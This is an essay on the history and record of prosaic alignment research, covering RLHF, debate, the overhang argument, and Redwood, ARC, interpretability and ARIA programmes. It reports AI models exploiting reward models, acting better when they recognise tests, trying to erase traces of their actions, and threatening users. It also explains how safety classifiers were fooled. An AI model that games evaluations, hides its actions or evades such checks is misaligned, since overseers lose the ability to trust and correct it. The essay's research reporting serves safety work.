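Others made bolder versions of the same forecast. Around 2018 Amodei wrote a long, unpublished document on what he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis. In 2019 Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, argued to its safety team that human-level AI was about six years away. Ngo, who was there, says almost nobody else at DeepMind agreed. Amodei and Leike were closer to the truth than most of their colleagues, but both had expected human-level AI to exist by now.

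### Three ways to extend human judgement

The simplest plan for aligning prosaic AI is RLHF. Christiano expected it to run into trouble eventually, once AI's plans became too clever for people to judge or AI could get away with behaving badly. He thought it very unclear whether these problems would become fatal before or after AI had transformed society.

By about 2018, researchers had proposed three ways to help people judge work that was too hard for them to judge alone: iterated amplification (Christiano), debate (Geoffrey Irving of OpenAI) and recursive reward modelling (Leike). All three break a hard judgement into easier ones.

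For example, suppose a 600-page report concludes that a road bridge collapsed because its bolts had rusted. An official with one hour to spare wants to know whether the evidence supports this. The official could split the question up:

- What load was on the bridge when it fell? *120 tonnes.*
- What load could the bolts carry when they were new?
  - How many bolts were there? *40.*
  - How much could each one carry? *5 tonnes.*
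- How much of their strength had rust removed? *30%.*

New bolts could carry 200 tonnes and rusted ones 140, still more than 120. So rust alone doesn't explain the collapse, and the official learned this without reading the whole report.

In **iterated amplification**, AI systems answer the smaller questions:

1. A person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of an AI that can handle easy ones.
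2. Developers train a new AI to give the same answers directly, without the slow process of splitting and combining.
3. The person gets copies of the new AI, moves on to harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

If every question splits into three, after four rounds the AI does work equivalent to giving 81 simple answers. The hope is that a person can supervise each step.

In **debate**, one AI argues that the report supports its conclusion and another that it doesn't. If the first claims that rust had removed half the bolts' strength, the second can point to the page with the laboratory's measurement, and the official only has to read that page. A question that splits into three at each of ten levels has 59,049 questions at the bottom, but the debaters follow only one path down, taking the part they disagree about at each level. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

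In **recursive reward modelling**, AI helpers help a person grade another AI's work. For example, if developers are training an AI to write accident reports, an official rates its drafts while one helper checks the arithmetic and another traces the sources. The developers have already trained these helpers the same way on easier tasks.

Small errors can add up in any such method. If 81 simple answers are each 99% reliable and their errors are independent, the chance that all are right is only 44%. Some questions may also be hard to split, such as those that take months of study to understand. Yudkowsky's deeper objection to amplification, which Ngo broadly shares, is that even if all the parts are safe, their combined reasoning might lead to something dangerous. The method may therefore only move the alignment problem into the way the parts interact.

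### How the methods did in tests

Ought, a nonprofit led by Andreas Stuhlmüller, tested the idea on people before language models were good enough. In its 2018 and 2019 experiments, each participant spent a few minutes on one piece of a larger problem and saw little or none of the rest. In one version, programmers took ten-minute turns on a math puzzle and left notes for the next person. The experiments did not settle whether many short contributions can replace one person's long effort.

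Ought then turned to Elicit, a tool that uses language models to search for scientific papers and extract their findings. It splits a literature review into steps that a user can check. Elicit became an independent company in 2023. Ought had built a useful product but had not answered its original question.

OpenAI tried splitting tasks in 2021, when it trained a model to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, so people could judge each step without reading the book. Its book summaries matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of books.

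The quantitative evidence for debate is better. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits, with a simple program as the judge. The judge saw only six pixels of each picture. It identified the right digit 59% of the time when the pixels were random and 89% of the time when two AI debaters took turns choosing them.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges had not read. Human judges chose correctly between two answers 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Language model judges improved from 48% to 76%. These are large gains, but the debaters' main advantage was being able to see and quote the story. People who supervise a superhuman AI might have all the same documents and still be unable to follow its reasoning. A Google DeepMind study that year found that debate helped most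 when the judge was missing information and had mixed results when the judge could see everything.

Earlier debates between people at OpenAI had exposed another problem. A dishonest debater could build an argument so long and tangled that the honest one couldn't find the mistake in it, even knowing there was one. Arb Research lists a 2025 proposal by Jonah Brown-Cohen and Irving, called prover-estimator debate, to address this problem. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that under certain conditions an honest debater can win without doing much more computation than a dishonest opponent. Researchers don't yet know how often real questions meet those conditions.

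These methods also matured much later than Christiano planned. He wanted a first amplification system that used language models by the end of 2018, and has said his schedule was about two and a half times too optimistic. He also expected debate and task-splitting to give interesting results with a medium-sized version of GPT-3, and now thinks his estimate of the model size needed was off by a factor of about 100. He considers this the best argument that his early work had little impact, since researchers could have waited for larger models and spent the time on something else.

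Most of the field has settled on the simpler approach of adjusting current models until they behave well. Arb Research estimated in its 2025 review that more than 500 people were working on this in some sense. It also listed the approach's assumptions, including that progress will be smooth, that making AI capable is harder than aligning it, and that deceiving people will be hard for a model without practice. So this approach has also become a bet on a particular future, one where alignment is fairly easy.

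Scalable oversight has continued in a less ambitious form. Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced many human ratings with ratings by an AI that judges answers against written principles. Ngo argues that this isn't the principled next step that RLHF's inventors promised, and knows of only two attempts at such work inside OpenAI, neither of which went far. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, says that much of the team's recent work applies obvious techniques to problems specific to Anthropic's training system. Anthropic doesn't publish all of this work, so outsiders can't easily judge progress since 2025.

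### From a backflip to ChatGPT

Only the first step of the plan succeeded. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of an AI playing a video game or controlling a simulated robot, and asked which they preferred. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the AI trained on the reward model's scores. The AI learned well although people judged less than 1% of what it did. It could learn a complicated new behaviour, such as a backflip, from about an hour of someone's time.

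The reward model gives each clip a score, *r*, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. If A leads by three points, it predicts 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices.

The experiments showed that it was practical to train AI on expensive human judgements, which most machine learning researchers Christiano spoke to before 2017 had doubted. OpenAI's safety researchers then moved on to language models. Irving led the first project, which finished in 2019, and Christiano then led one on summarising text. In that project, a little training against the reward model produced summaries that people liked better, but too much made them worse, because the language model learned to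 exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Even Yudkowsky praised the second project, because the researchers had expected the method to break down under pressure and had measured when it did. Hearing about this praise moved Ngo somewhat towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet at the time and only looked bad in hindsight.

OpenAI then applied the method to its products. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. As *InstructionCP* (2024) summarises, the process has three stages:

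1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model learns to imitate good example answers.
2. **Reward modelling.** A second model learns to predict which answers people prefer.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The first model trains to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

Raters preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of what to do. So training a model to be helpful could matter more to users than making it 100 times larger.

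ChatGPT followed in November 2022. It combined ideas from InstructGPT with much of the code from WebGPT, an earlier system that answered questions by browsing the internet. A researcher who was on the team around then described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, making it the fastest-growing consumer application up to then.

### Did safety researchers speed up AI?

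This success is also the main charge against prosaic alignment. In August 2026 Ngo argued in *What just happened?* that safety researchers at the three leading companies had done a large part of the work that made AI more capable, and had justified it as alignment research:

- At OpenAI, Amodei led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 chips, arguing in part that safety research needed stronger models. Other researchers joined WebGPT because they hoped that a model that could look things up would be more honest.
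- At DeepMind, Irving arrived from OpenAI and persuaded sceptical colleagues to take language models seriously. He started the company's first large one with a colleague, and then led the work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF.
- At Anthropic, the first research paper described a general-purpose assistant as a "laboratory for alignment". The company had to build the assistant before it could study how to align it.

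Ngo isn't confident that faster AI has been bad for the world. He mainly objects that people who had set out to advance alignment more than capabilities did the opposite and did not admit it. Christiano once set himself a similar standard in *AI alignment topics*, an undated note on what he wanted to fund, which asked for work that "advances AI alignment more than it advances AI in general".

Christiano (2023) had defended his own record three years before Ngo's essay, in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He argued that researchers need to try basic solutions before they can work on harder problems, and that without RLHF they could only have speculated about how it would fail. He also argued that RLHF made little difference to AI companies' income at the time, because training a model to imitate good examples works nearly as well.

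Ngo cites the InstructGPT result against that last claim, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Ngo says the 175-billion-parameter model that lost had already had supervised fine-tuning, but it was plain GPT-3. InstructGPT had learned from both good examples and human preferences, so the result doesn't show how much the preference training added. Ouyang and colleagues also compared their models with a fine-tuned one, and raters preferred the RLHF models, though the comparison didn't involve paying customers. Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, pointed out that the system had trained on raters' preferences and so might have learned to please raters specifically. Ngo conceded that this could shrink the advantage considerably.

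Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in early 2023, threatened and insulted some of its users. Ngo believes that Microsoft had not used RLHF and that the chatbot's behavior shows how much a product needs it. But one commenter on Christiano's essay blamed poor supervised training, because the chatbot also repeated itself in ways that better models without RLHF did not. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is closer to Ngo's view. He had expected RLHF to be too simple to work, but concluded after Sparrow that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

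RLHF probably mattered more to the first successful chatbots than Christiano allows. How much time it cost is a separate question, and people have made very different guesses:

| Who made the guess | What sped AI up | How much sooner advanced AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
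| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| A commenter on Ngo's essay | The whole AI safety community | At most 2–4 years |

Habryka and Christiano reached their estimates for ChatGPT while debating its effect on AI investment. Habryka guessed that the release had the same effect as adding $10 billion. Christiano thought this far too high until he learned that Habryka was counting $200–500 billion of total investment, which made ChatGPT's contribution only 2–5%. Habryka's estimate in weeks was higher because he thought this money would go more directly toward building advanced AI, and that a race between Google and Microsoft could do further damage. Both made these guesses in early 2023, before most of the investment boom.

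Christiano also thinks that critics are focusing on the wrong thing, and that the stronger argument for harm is that safety researchers helped to train large language models at all. He told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2, although Irving and Amodei had.

### The overhang argument

Christiano also gave a reason why delay might not have helped. If safety researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. This is the overhang argument, which has four premises:

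1. Some of the things that drive AI progress, such as computer chips, keep improving even if nobody makes full use of them.
2. People who make easy improvements now leave fewer for later, so later progress is slower.
3. Time is worth more when AI is close to being dangerous, because researchers can study real failures and governments take the risk seriously.
4. Progress now doesn't attract so much extra money and talent that it speeds up later progress too.

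In 2023 Christiano put rough numbers on a similar case, that of improving language model agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. He guessed that speeding AI up by one day in this way would give back about half a day later, with anything from zero to 0.9 being reasonable. He also guessed that a day of safety research near the dangerous stage is worth at least two days now. If *g* is the number of days given back and *v* is the value of each one, the net gain is *g* × *v* − 1:

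| Days given back later | If a later day is worth 2 | If a later day is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −2 | −3 |

On Christiano's central numbers, speeding up does neither good nor harm. He thought the value of a later day might be much higher than two for government policy, which would make speeding up worthwhile. But he also noted that the amount given back must average zero across all kinds of progress, because speeding up everything by a day makes dangerous AI arrive a day sooner.

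This is a serious problem for a community that uses the argument widely. Ngo notes that people have used it to defend faster work on algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness of AI. Each defense assumes that something else will limit progress later, but as people ease more of the possible bottlenecks, fewer remain to limit it.

The first premise has held up fairly well. ChatGPT surprised people because language models were already better than most had realised. The second is harder to check. The third is plausible, since MIRI's leaders only saw a real opening for government action after the public had used such systems. The fourth looks the weakest, because ChatGPT's success drew enormous sums into AI, much of which companies spent on chips.

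Defenders reply that the rush for chips would have started whenever people noticed what AI could do, and that a later rush would have been steeper. They accept that speeding up brings dangerous AI sooner, but say the relevant comparison is the pace of progress *at each level of ability*, which would be slower because fewer chips would exist at that earlier date. That would be true even if AI were improving its own software, since it would have fewer chips to run on.

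Suppose the supply of chips grows by 40% a year whatever safety researchers do, and that by holding back they delay new methods by one year. AI then reaches the dangerous stage a year later, with 40% more chips. Because 40% more chips can make progress at most 40% faster, a stage that would have lasted 12 months now lasts at least 8.6. Holding back therefore gains 12 months before the dangerous stage and loses at most 3.4 months during it. It does harm only if a month during that stage is worth more than about three and a half months before it.

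Someone could reasonably believe that, so the overhang argument isn't absurd. But the example assumes that the supply of chips doesn't depend on AI's success. If the early boom led companies to build enough extra chips that the dangerous stage starts with a larger supply than it otherwise would, speeding up has both lost time now and shortened the dangerous stage. One commenter on Ngo's essay thinks this is happening, because AI may begin to improve itself just as the supply of chips is growing fastest, and that would mean the attempt to use up the overhang came at nearly the worst time.

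### Would others have done it anyway?

Christiano also argued that somebody would have developed RLHF once it was commercially important. He pointed to John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder whose team built ChatGPT and who already specialised in reinforcement learning. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have avoided the work if safety researchers had argued against it. Ngo makes the same point about the whole industry. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all had chatbots of this kind in 2022, and safety researchers were deeply involved in all three. If those researchers went ahead because they expected the other companies to, they were partly predicting what other safety researchers would do.

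In a few cases, people did hold back. According to Amodei, Anthropic had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT came out and chose not to release it. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, so Anthropic's restraint gained little time. Some outside researchers noticed early on that language models give better answers if they reason step by step, and tried not to spread the idea. The idea became widely known within about two years of GPT-3's release. Christiano says several people had discovered it independently in the first two months, and OpenAI had discussed it even earlier. Leo Gao, who urged one group to keep quiet, is now unsure whether doing so made any difference.

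These cases suggest that one group can't delay an obvious idea for long by itself. They are weaker evidence of what would have happened if the safety researchers at all three companies had refused together. The ideas in these cases also took few resources to try, while RLHF required a team of skilled engineers, a large model and a steady supply of human ratings, so a rival might have needed longer to develop it. But *InstructionCP* describes several later methods that do a similar job more simply. One of them, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a label for whether each answer is desirable. Researchers developed these methods after RLHF had shown what human preferences could do, so it isn't clear how soon they would have found them otherwise.

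Some people think events have vindicated Christiano and Amodei. They were right about the kind of AI that was coming, and because people who worried about the danger helped build it, the leaders of some AI companies now discuss that danger in public. Marks finds Christiano's case for his past work mostly solid in retrospect, except for the overhang argument, which Marks considers weak. He thinks today's AI could do a great deal of damage but mostly doesn't, because it usually declines to. It also writes out much of its reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor, and it can help with some research that has no simple right answer. Marks believes building AI from language models probably contributed to all three.

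Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but attributes this mostly to luck. That is partly fair, since nobody in 2016 chose prosaic alignment because they foresaw models that would reason in readable English. But RLHF is one of the reasons current models usually follow their users' intentions, and Christiano's group developed it for that purpose. Marks adds that some commercial gain was unavoidable, because many of an AI product's most visible faults are alignment faults.

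Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. OpenAI could train one copy of the model behind the first ChatGPT only on good examples and another with RLHF as well, then see which one users keep coming back to. Internal plans from 2021 and 2022 would show how close Google and others were to releasing a chatbot, and whether they were waiting for RLHF. Investors' records and chip orders from the months around ChatGPT's release would show how much spending it caused and how much was already planned. The overhang argument would fail if AI started to improve much faster while chips were still scarce, because using up the spare chips early would not have prevented the sudden acceleration it was supposed to prevent.

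## Which ambitious technical programmes of the 2020s have delivered?

RLHF makes good behaviour common, but it can't rule out a rare disaster or show that a model will keep behaving well when nobody is checking. In the early 2020s several groups sought stronger assurance. Redwood Research tried to build a system that almost never fails, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) looked for a way to find out what a model knows. Interpretability researchers hoped to explain whole networks by their internal workings. From 2024 a British government programme sought mathematical proof that an AI's actions were safe.

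Lawrence Chan, who had worked on Redwood's project, concluded in *Have we already lost?* (April 2026) that none of the field's ambitious technical agendas had "really paid off in a massive way". All four programmes have changed course since they began.

### Redwood's injury filter

An AI that makes millions of decisions could cause a catastrophe by failing just once, and the situation that triggers the failure may never come up in ordinary training. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, tried to remove such failures through adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that fool a model and developers then train the model on them. Christiano had proposed the project. The method would work if the attacks covered enough of the ways the model could fail.

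Redwood used injuries in stories as a harmless substitute for catastrophes. One language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A second model, the classifier, had to block the new sentence if it injured any of the characters. Redwood trained the classifier on ordinary fan fiction and then attacked it in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe.
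2. GPT-3 paraphrased those passages to produce thousands more.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words affecting the score most and suggested replacements that would lower it.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious sentences missed in an ordinary test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to fool the classifier by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
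| Average time to fool it with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training made the classifier about twice as hard to fool but did not reduce its ordinary failure rate. That rate was already low because Redwood had set the classifier to block any sentence with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of describing an injury. The classifier also blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences. This was acceptable because the model writing the text could produce another sentence, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would have few users.

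Two misses would also add up at scale. The test contained 100,033 sentences, so at the same rate a system that judged 100 million would let about 2,000 injuries through.

The failures that contractors found after the training looked somewhat milder than before, but a member of the team used the tool to produce a severe one in about 40 minutes. In the passage, a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to let it through.

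Redwood then said publicly that it had fallen well short of its aim of building a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell. It also said that its first announcement had been too positive and that it regretted giving a misleading impression of its results. The team thought several of its own choices might explain the shortfall. Contractors had mostly written borderline cases, so the classifier was trained on few blatant ones. The team had also updated the model only once while collecting the final round of attacks, which let contractors reuse the same tricks.

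The task itself was also a problem, because the classifier could let an injury through by misunderstanding the sentence, whereas the AI that safety researchers fear most would do harm through skill, such as by hacking the computers it runs on. A larger model would have improved Redwood's results without teaching anyone much about alignment.

Redwood's adversarial training project is weak evidence against the method in general, and Redwood did not claim it proved that the method fails. It does show how easily a team can mistake a better score for reliability. Redwood next tried simpler tasks, and later moved to safeguards for models that may be misaligned.

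### ARC and the tampered camera

ARC started from the possibility that a model has information it doesn't report. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts what a bank's security camera will show. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may correctly predict footage of a quiet room even though its internal calculations reflect the burglary. ARC called the problem of extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge".

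The obvious solution is to train the model to answer questions such as "Is the money still there?", using cases where people know the answer, but this could teach it to say what a person watching the footage would believe instead of what is true. Both habits give the same answers whenever the people are right, so the training rewards them equally. The answers differ only when the camera has fooled everyone, which is when people need the true one.

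ARC then looked for a way round this by asking why a model behaves as it does. If researchers could explain why the model usually predicts a quiet room, they might notice when it made the same prediction for a different reason. ARC calls these explanations heuristic arguments. They resemble the rough but reasoned estimates that mathematicians make before they have a proof. A computer would have to find them, because modern networks are far too large for people to explain by hand.

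The work has since turned towards estimating how often a model will do something terrible. *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how much a good explanation could save. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is:

1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 in 10¹⁸

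Finding one catastrophe by testing the model on random inputs would take about a billion billion of them. Someone who knew how the model worked could instead test each of the three conditions separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the estimated probabilities. That estimate would be right only if the conditions were independent. If the third condition always held whenever the first two did, a catastrophe would be a million times more likely than estimated.

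ARC now organises its research around the matching sampling principle. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), the principle holds that for any type of network, some method of calculating from the network's internals does at least as well on average as running it on random inputs. The method must not rely on unseen behaviour resembling observed behaviour, since a deceptive model could behave well on every test.

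By May 2026 ARC had a method of this kind for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network. It starts with the statistics of the inputs and calculates those of each layer in turn. The method estimates the network's average output more efficiently than sampling. ARC has launched a public contest to improve on it.

This is a real mathematical result, but it applies on average to networks with random weights. Training adds structure to a network, and a dangerous habit would be part of that structure. In ARC's earlier work on the probability of rare outputs, its methods also beat simple sampling, according to *Low probability estimation*. ARC then moved to simpler random networks to get the theory right. Its researchers still can't explain even very small trained networks to their own standard, and ARC says it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of how to use learned structure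 in its estimates.

Researchers have made the least progress on the idea closest to the bank camera example. Nobody has stated "the right answer for the wrong reason" as a precise mathematical conjecture, and the researcher who described the agenda could not say how a detector for it would work.

Cryptography may set a further limit. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If training could scramble a network in this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless. ARC's answer is to watch the network during training and record each new piece of structure as it forms.

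Christiano returned to run ARC in August 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* (2026) he divides its plan into two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour was, so a computer could search for explanations much as training searches for abilities. He gives this less than an even chance.

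Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. Counting some smaller benefits too, he thinks a few years of ARC's work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he expects ARC to have a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

This bet is unusually clear because it comes with a probability, an estimated benefit and a rough date for first judging whether it has worked. Christiano justifies it by estimating a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. People would then need another approach ready, and would have months or years to finish it, not decades.

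Part of the case against ARC's work comes from Christiano himself. He thinks existing methods will probably not break down in principle, but that companies could still apply them badly and lose control. Research at ARC does little to prevent that.

### Reading a network's features

Mechanistic interpretability is a similar bet with a different method. Its more ambitious researchers hoped to break a network into parts that people could understand, then check whether any were dangerous.

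A network processes text by turning it into long lists of numbers called activations. A single number rarely stands for one concept, because a network stores far more concepts than the list has numbers. It does this by giving each concept its own pattern of numbers, which researchers call a feature.

For example, suppose a tiny network has two places in its list and three concepts to store:

| Concept | Pattern |
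|---|---|
| Dogs | (1, 0) |
| Paris | (0, 1) |
| Anger | (0.6, 0.8) |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from as few features as possible. If the activations are (3, 4), they could mean three units of dogs plus four of Paris, or five units of anger. The autoencoder would use anger, which takes only one feature. It learns the features from a large number of activations, without being given a list of concepts, and people then name each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

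The example also shows a weakness of the method, because the autoencoder's neat explanation is wrong if the text really was about dogs in Paris.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and then tested whether they were useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activations, even when users had disguised them with a trick the detector had not seen. They compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, a much simpler tool that learns one weighted sum of the activations from labelled examples.

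The probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Detectors that used a single feature from the autoencoder couldn't fit even the training examples. Those that combined about 20 features could, but they did worse than the probe on the unfamiliar requests. The team had expected the opposite, because they thought a detector built from a few meaningful features would be harder to mislead.

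The features were useful for finding a flaw in the data. One of the best at separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for punctuation. The team fixed the data, which helped the probe as well.

Other tests were also discouraging. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could spot flaws in data about as well as autoencoders could, though the check wasn't fully independent because two of DeepMind's researchers were co-authors. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were all known, and they recovered only 9% of those features. Autoencoders may do better or worse on real networks, but nobody has a list of those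 networks' true features to check against.

In July 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, discussed this change of view with the podcaster Rob Wiblin. According to *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he no longer expected anyone to understand models well enough to give robust guarantees, but thought partial understanding was already useful.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its change of course around the start of December. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes disappointment with ambitious work across the field, including the team's own. The team now picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a task on today's models that measures progress, and tries the simplest methods first. It thinks it would have learned much faster in 2024 by working this way than by measuring how accurately autoencoders reconstructed activations.

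The team still regards full reverse-engineering as one bet among several. It gave most weight to work that would produce results within about ten years, especially within two to five, so a researcher who expects a longer wait has less reason to follow the team.

### Interpretability in Anthropic's audits

Anthropic has continued to invest in interpretability, and one of its audits is the best evidence that the field has produced useful results. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the company ran its usual alignment tests and found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved especially well when it recognised one.

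Anthropic's researchers calculated the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one that looked like a test and one that didn't. They then reran the alignment tests while subtracting this difference from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%, according to Google DeepMind. Without access to the model's internals, Anthropic might have mistaken the 0% from a broken test for a very good result.

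Some of the 8% may come from side effects of changing the model's activations. The method was very simple, but sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

Anthropic has since used autoencoders in these audits too. Its report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists them among the company's "practical tools for investigating model behavior". Anthropic also used them on Claude Mythos Preview, which its *System Card* (2026) called the company's most capable model to date. The autoencoders' features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the methods.

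Anthropic's staff searched for and read conversations in which worrying features were unusually active. They found two clear cases in which the model had tried to remove traces of what it had done. The procedure had become routine by the time Anthropic repeated it on a later model, Claude Opus 4.7.

This fits the prediction by Smith and colleagues that autoencoders would remain useful for finding things nobody had known to look for, even if simpler tools did better once people knew what they wanted to find. A search like Anthropic's can reveal bad behaviour, but it can't show that there is none, because the autoencoder may have no feature for that behaviour. The original hope was to understand a network well enough to rule out hidden dangers, and no company has come close to that.

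### Safeguarded AI

The most demanding kind of assurance is mathematical proof. In April 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, announced £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer. The Next Web's *'British DARPA' to build AI gatekeepers for 'quantitative safety guarantees'* (2024) reported that ARIA wanted safety standards for AI like those in nuclear power and passenger aviation, and aimed to show by the end of the programme that the approach worked in one field.

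The plan relied on a "gatekeeper" that would check what another AI wanted to do. In an electricity grid, for example, it would work like this:

1. Experts and AI systems write a mathematical model of the grid.
2. People specify what they will accept, perhaps a chance of a blackout no higher than one in a million.
3. An AI proposes a plan for running the grid, along with a proof that the plan meets the specification in the model.
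4. A small, trusted program checks the proof, and the gatekeeper allows the plan only if the proof is correct.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the operators don't have to trust the AI that wrote the plan. But they still need an accurate model of the grid and a correct specification. If the model lists a cable's capacity as higher than it is, the plan may cause a blackout even if its proof is flawless.

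ARIA wanted to do more than run a safe grid. It hoped that a successful demonstration would help persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Within about two years it had changed most of this plan:

| When | What ARIA changed | Its main reason |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Cancelled an £18 million effort to develop specialised AI for the programme | General-purpose models would probably soon have the same abilities |
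| By May 2026 | Dropped a second round of funding for uses such as power grids, and turned to cybersecurity | AI was advancing faster than expected, and the need for secure software was urgent |
| May 2026 | Gave up its focus on international agreement about gatekeepers, and aimed to make society more resilient | Agreement in time had become less likely |

The first decision was to stop the competition for £18 million just before its deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalled telling colleagues that he would probably not choose any of the competing teams. One colleague asked why they didn't stop straight away, and they did. This was embarrassing, but it cost less than funding research that the leading companies were about to make unnecessary.

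*Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's new thesis accompanying the change of direction, says that ARIA moved the £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann had by then succeeded Dalrymple as director. The total budget is still £59 million, and the programme will end in late 2027.

The original plan assumed that the most dangerous AI might stay off the open market, which would leave room for a safer way to deploy it. ARIA now says this assumption has proved wrong. Companies sold powerful general-purpose models to the public before anyone had built a gatekeeper for them.

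In December 2026 ARIA is inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and another group then attacks what they have built. A US military research programme set a precedent years ago by showing that verified software could survive determined attacks, even on a helicopter with people on board. But writing the proofs took so much labour that few others had the resources to do it.

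AI could make this far less work. Ammann's thesis cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program, a task estimated to take a human engineer two to 17 weeks. Models are also getting better at proving programs correct, which is a separate task from writing them.

The new aim looks more achievable, but it offers a different kind of safety. ARIA first wanted guarantees about what an AI does in the world, and now mainly wants them about software that an AI has written. A verified firewall could stop a misaligned AI from breaking into a water company, but not from giving a minister bad advice, because nobody knows how to specify good advice mathematically.

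### Was Chan right?

Chan judged a slightly different list of programmes. It included ARC and ambitious interpretability but left out Safeguarded AI, and it added singular learning theory (a mathematical approach to how networks change during training) and plans for AI scientists that explain the world without pursuing goals of their own. Chan wrote the essay very quickly and didn't say what a massive payoff would look like.

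By a reasonable standard, a programme has delivered if it lets a developer rule out some serious danger that the developer couldn't rule out before. None of the four programmes meets this standard. Redwood's classifier still failed badly, ARC's best method works on random networks, interpretability can find some problems but can't rule out others, and ARIA has not demonstrated a gatekeeper.

This research has still achieved something. The Sonnet 4.5 audit changed the results of a safety test on a model shortly before its public release, and DeepMind's linear probes could monitor for harmful requests using little compute. But both came from simple methods and a partial understanding, so they are better evidence for the pragmatic approach than for the ambitious one.

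The results also don't show that the bets were foolish, since a few long shots can easily all fail. The four bets aren't fully independent, because ARC's work and ambitious interpretability both need networks to have explanations that someone can find with a feasible amount of effort. If networks don't have such explanations, both will fail.

Some of the programmes may do better once AI can do most of the work. ARC is hiring someone to automate as much of its work as possible. Its problems suit automation well, because researchers can divide them into many pieces, one for each type of network, and can measure whether a new method beats sampling. Proofs suit automation even better, because a checker accepts or rejects each one. Dalrymple argues that AI companies could use the same checker to train their models, and that it would be much harder to cheat than an ordinary set of tests, because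 a proof has to cover every case.

Interpretability has a weaker version of this advantage. AI agents can already carry out some of its investigations, but there is no list of true features to check their findings against. Running more agents could therefore produce many plausible explanations and leave people unsure which to believe.

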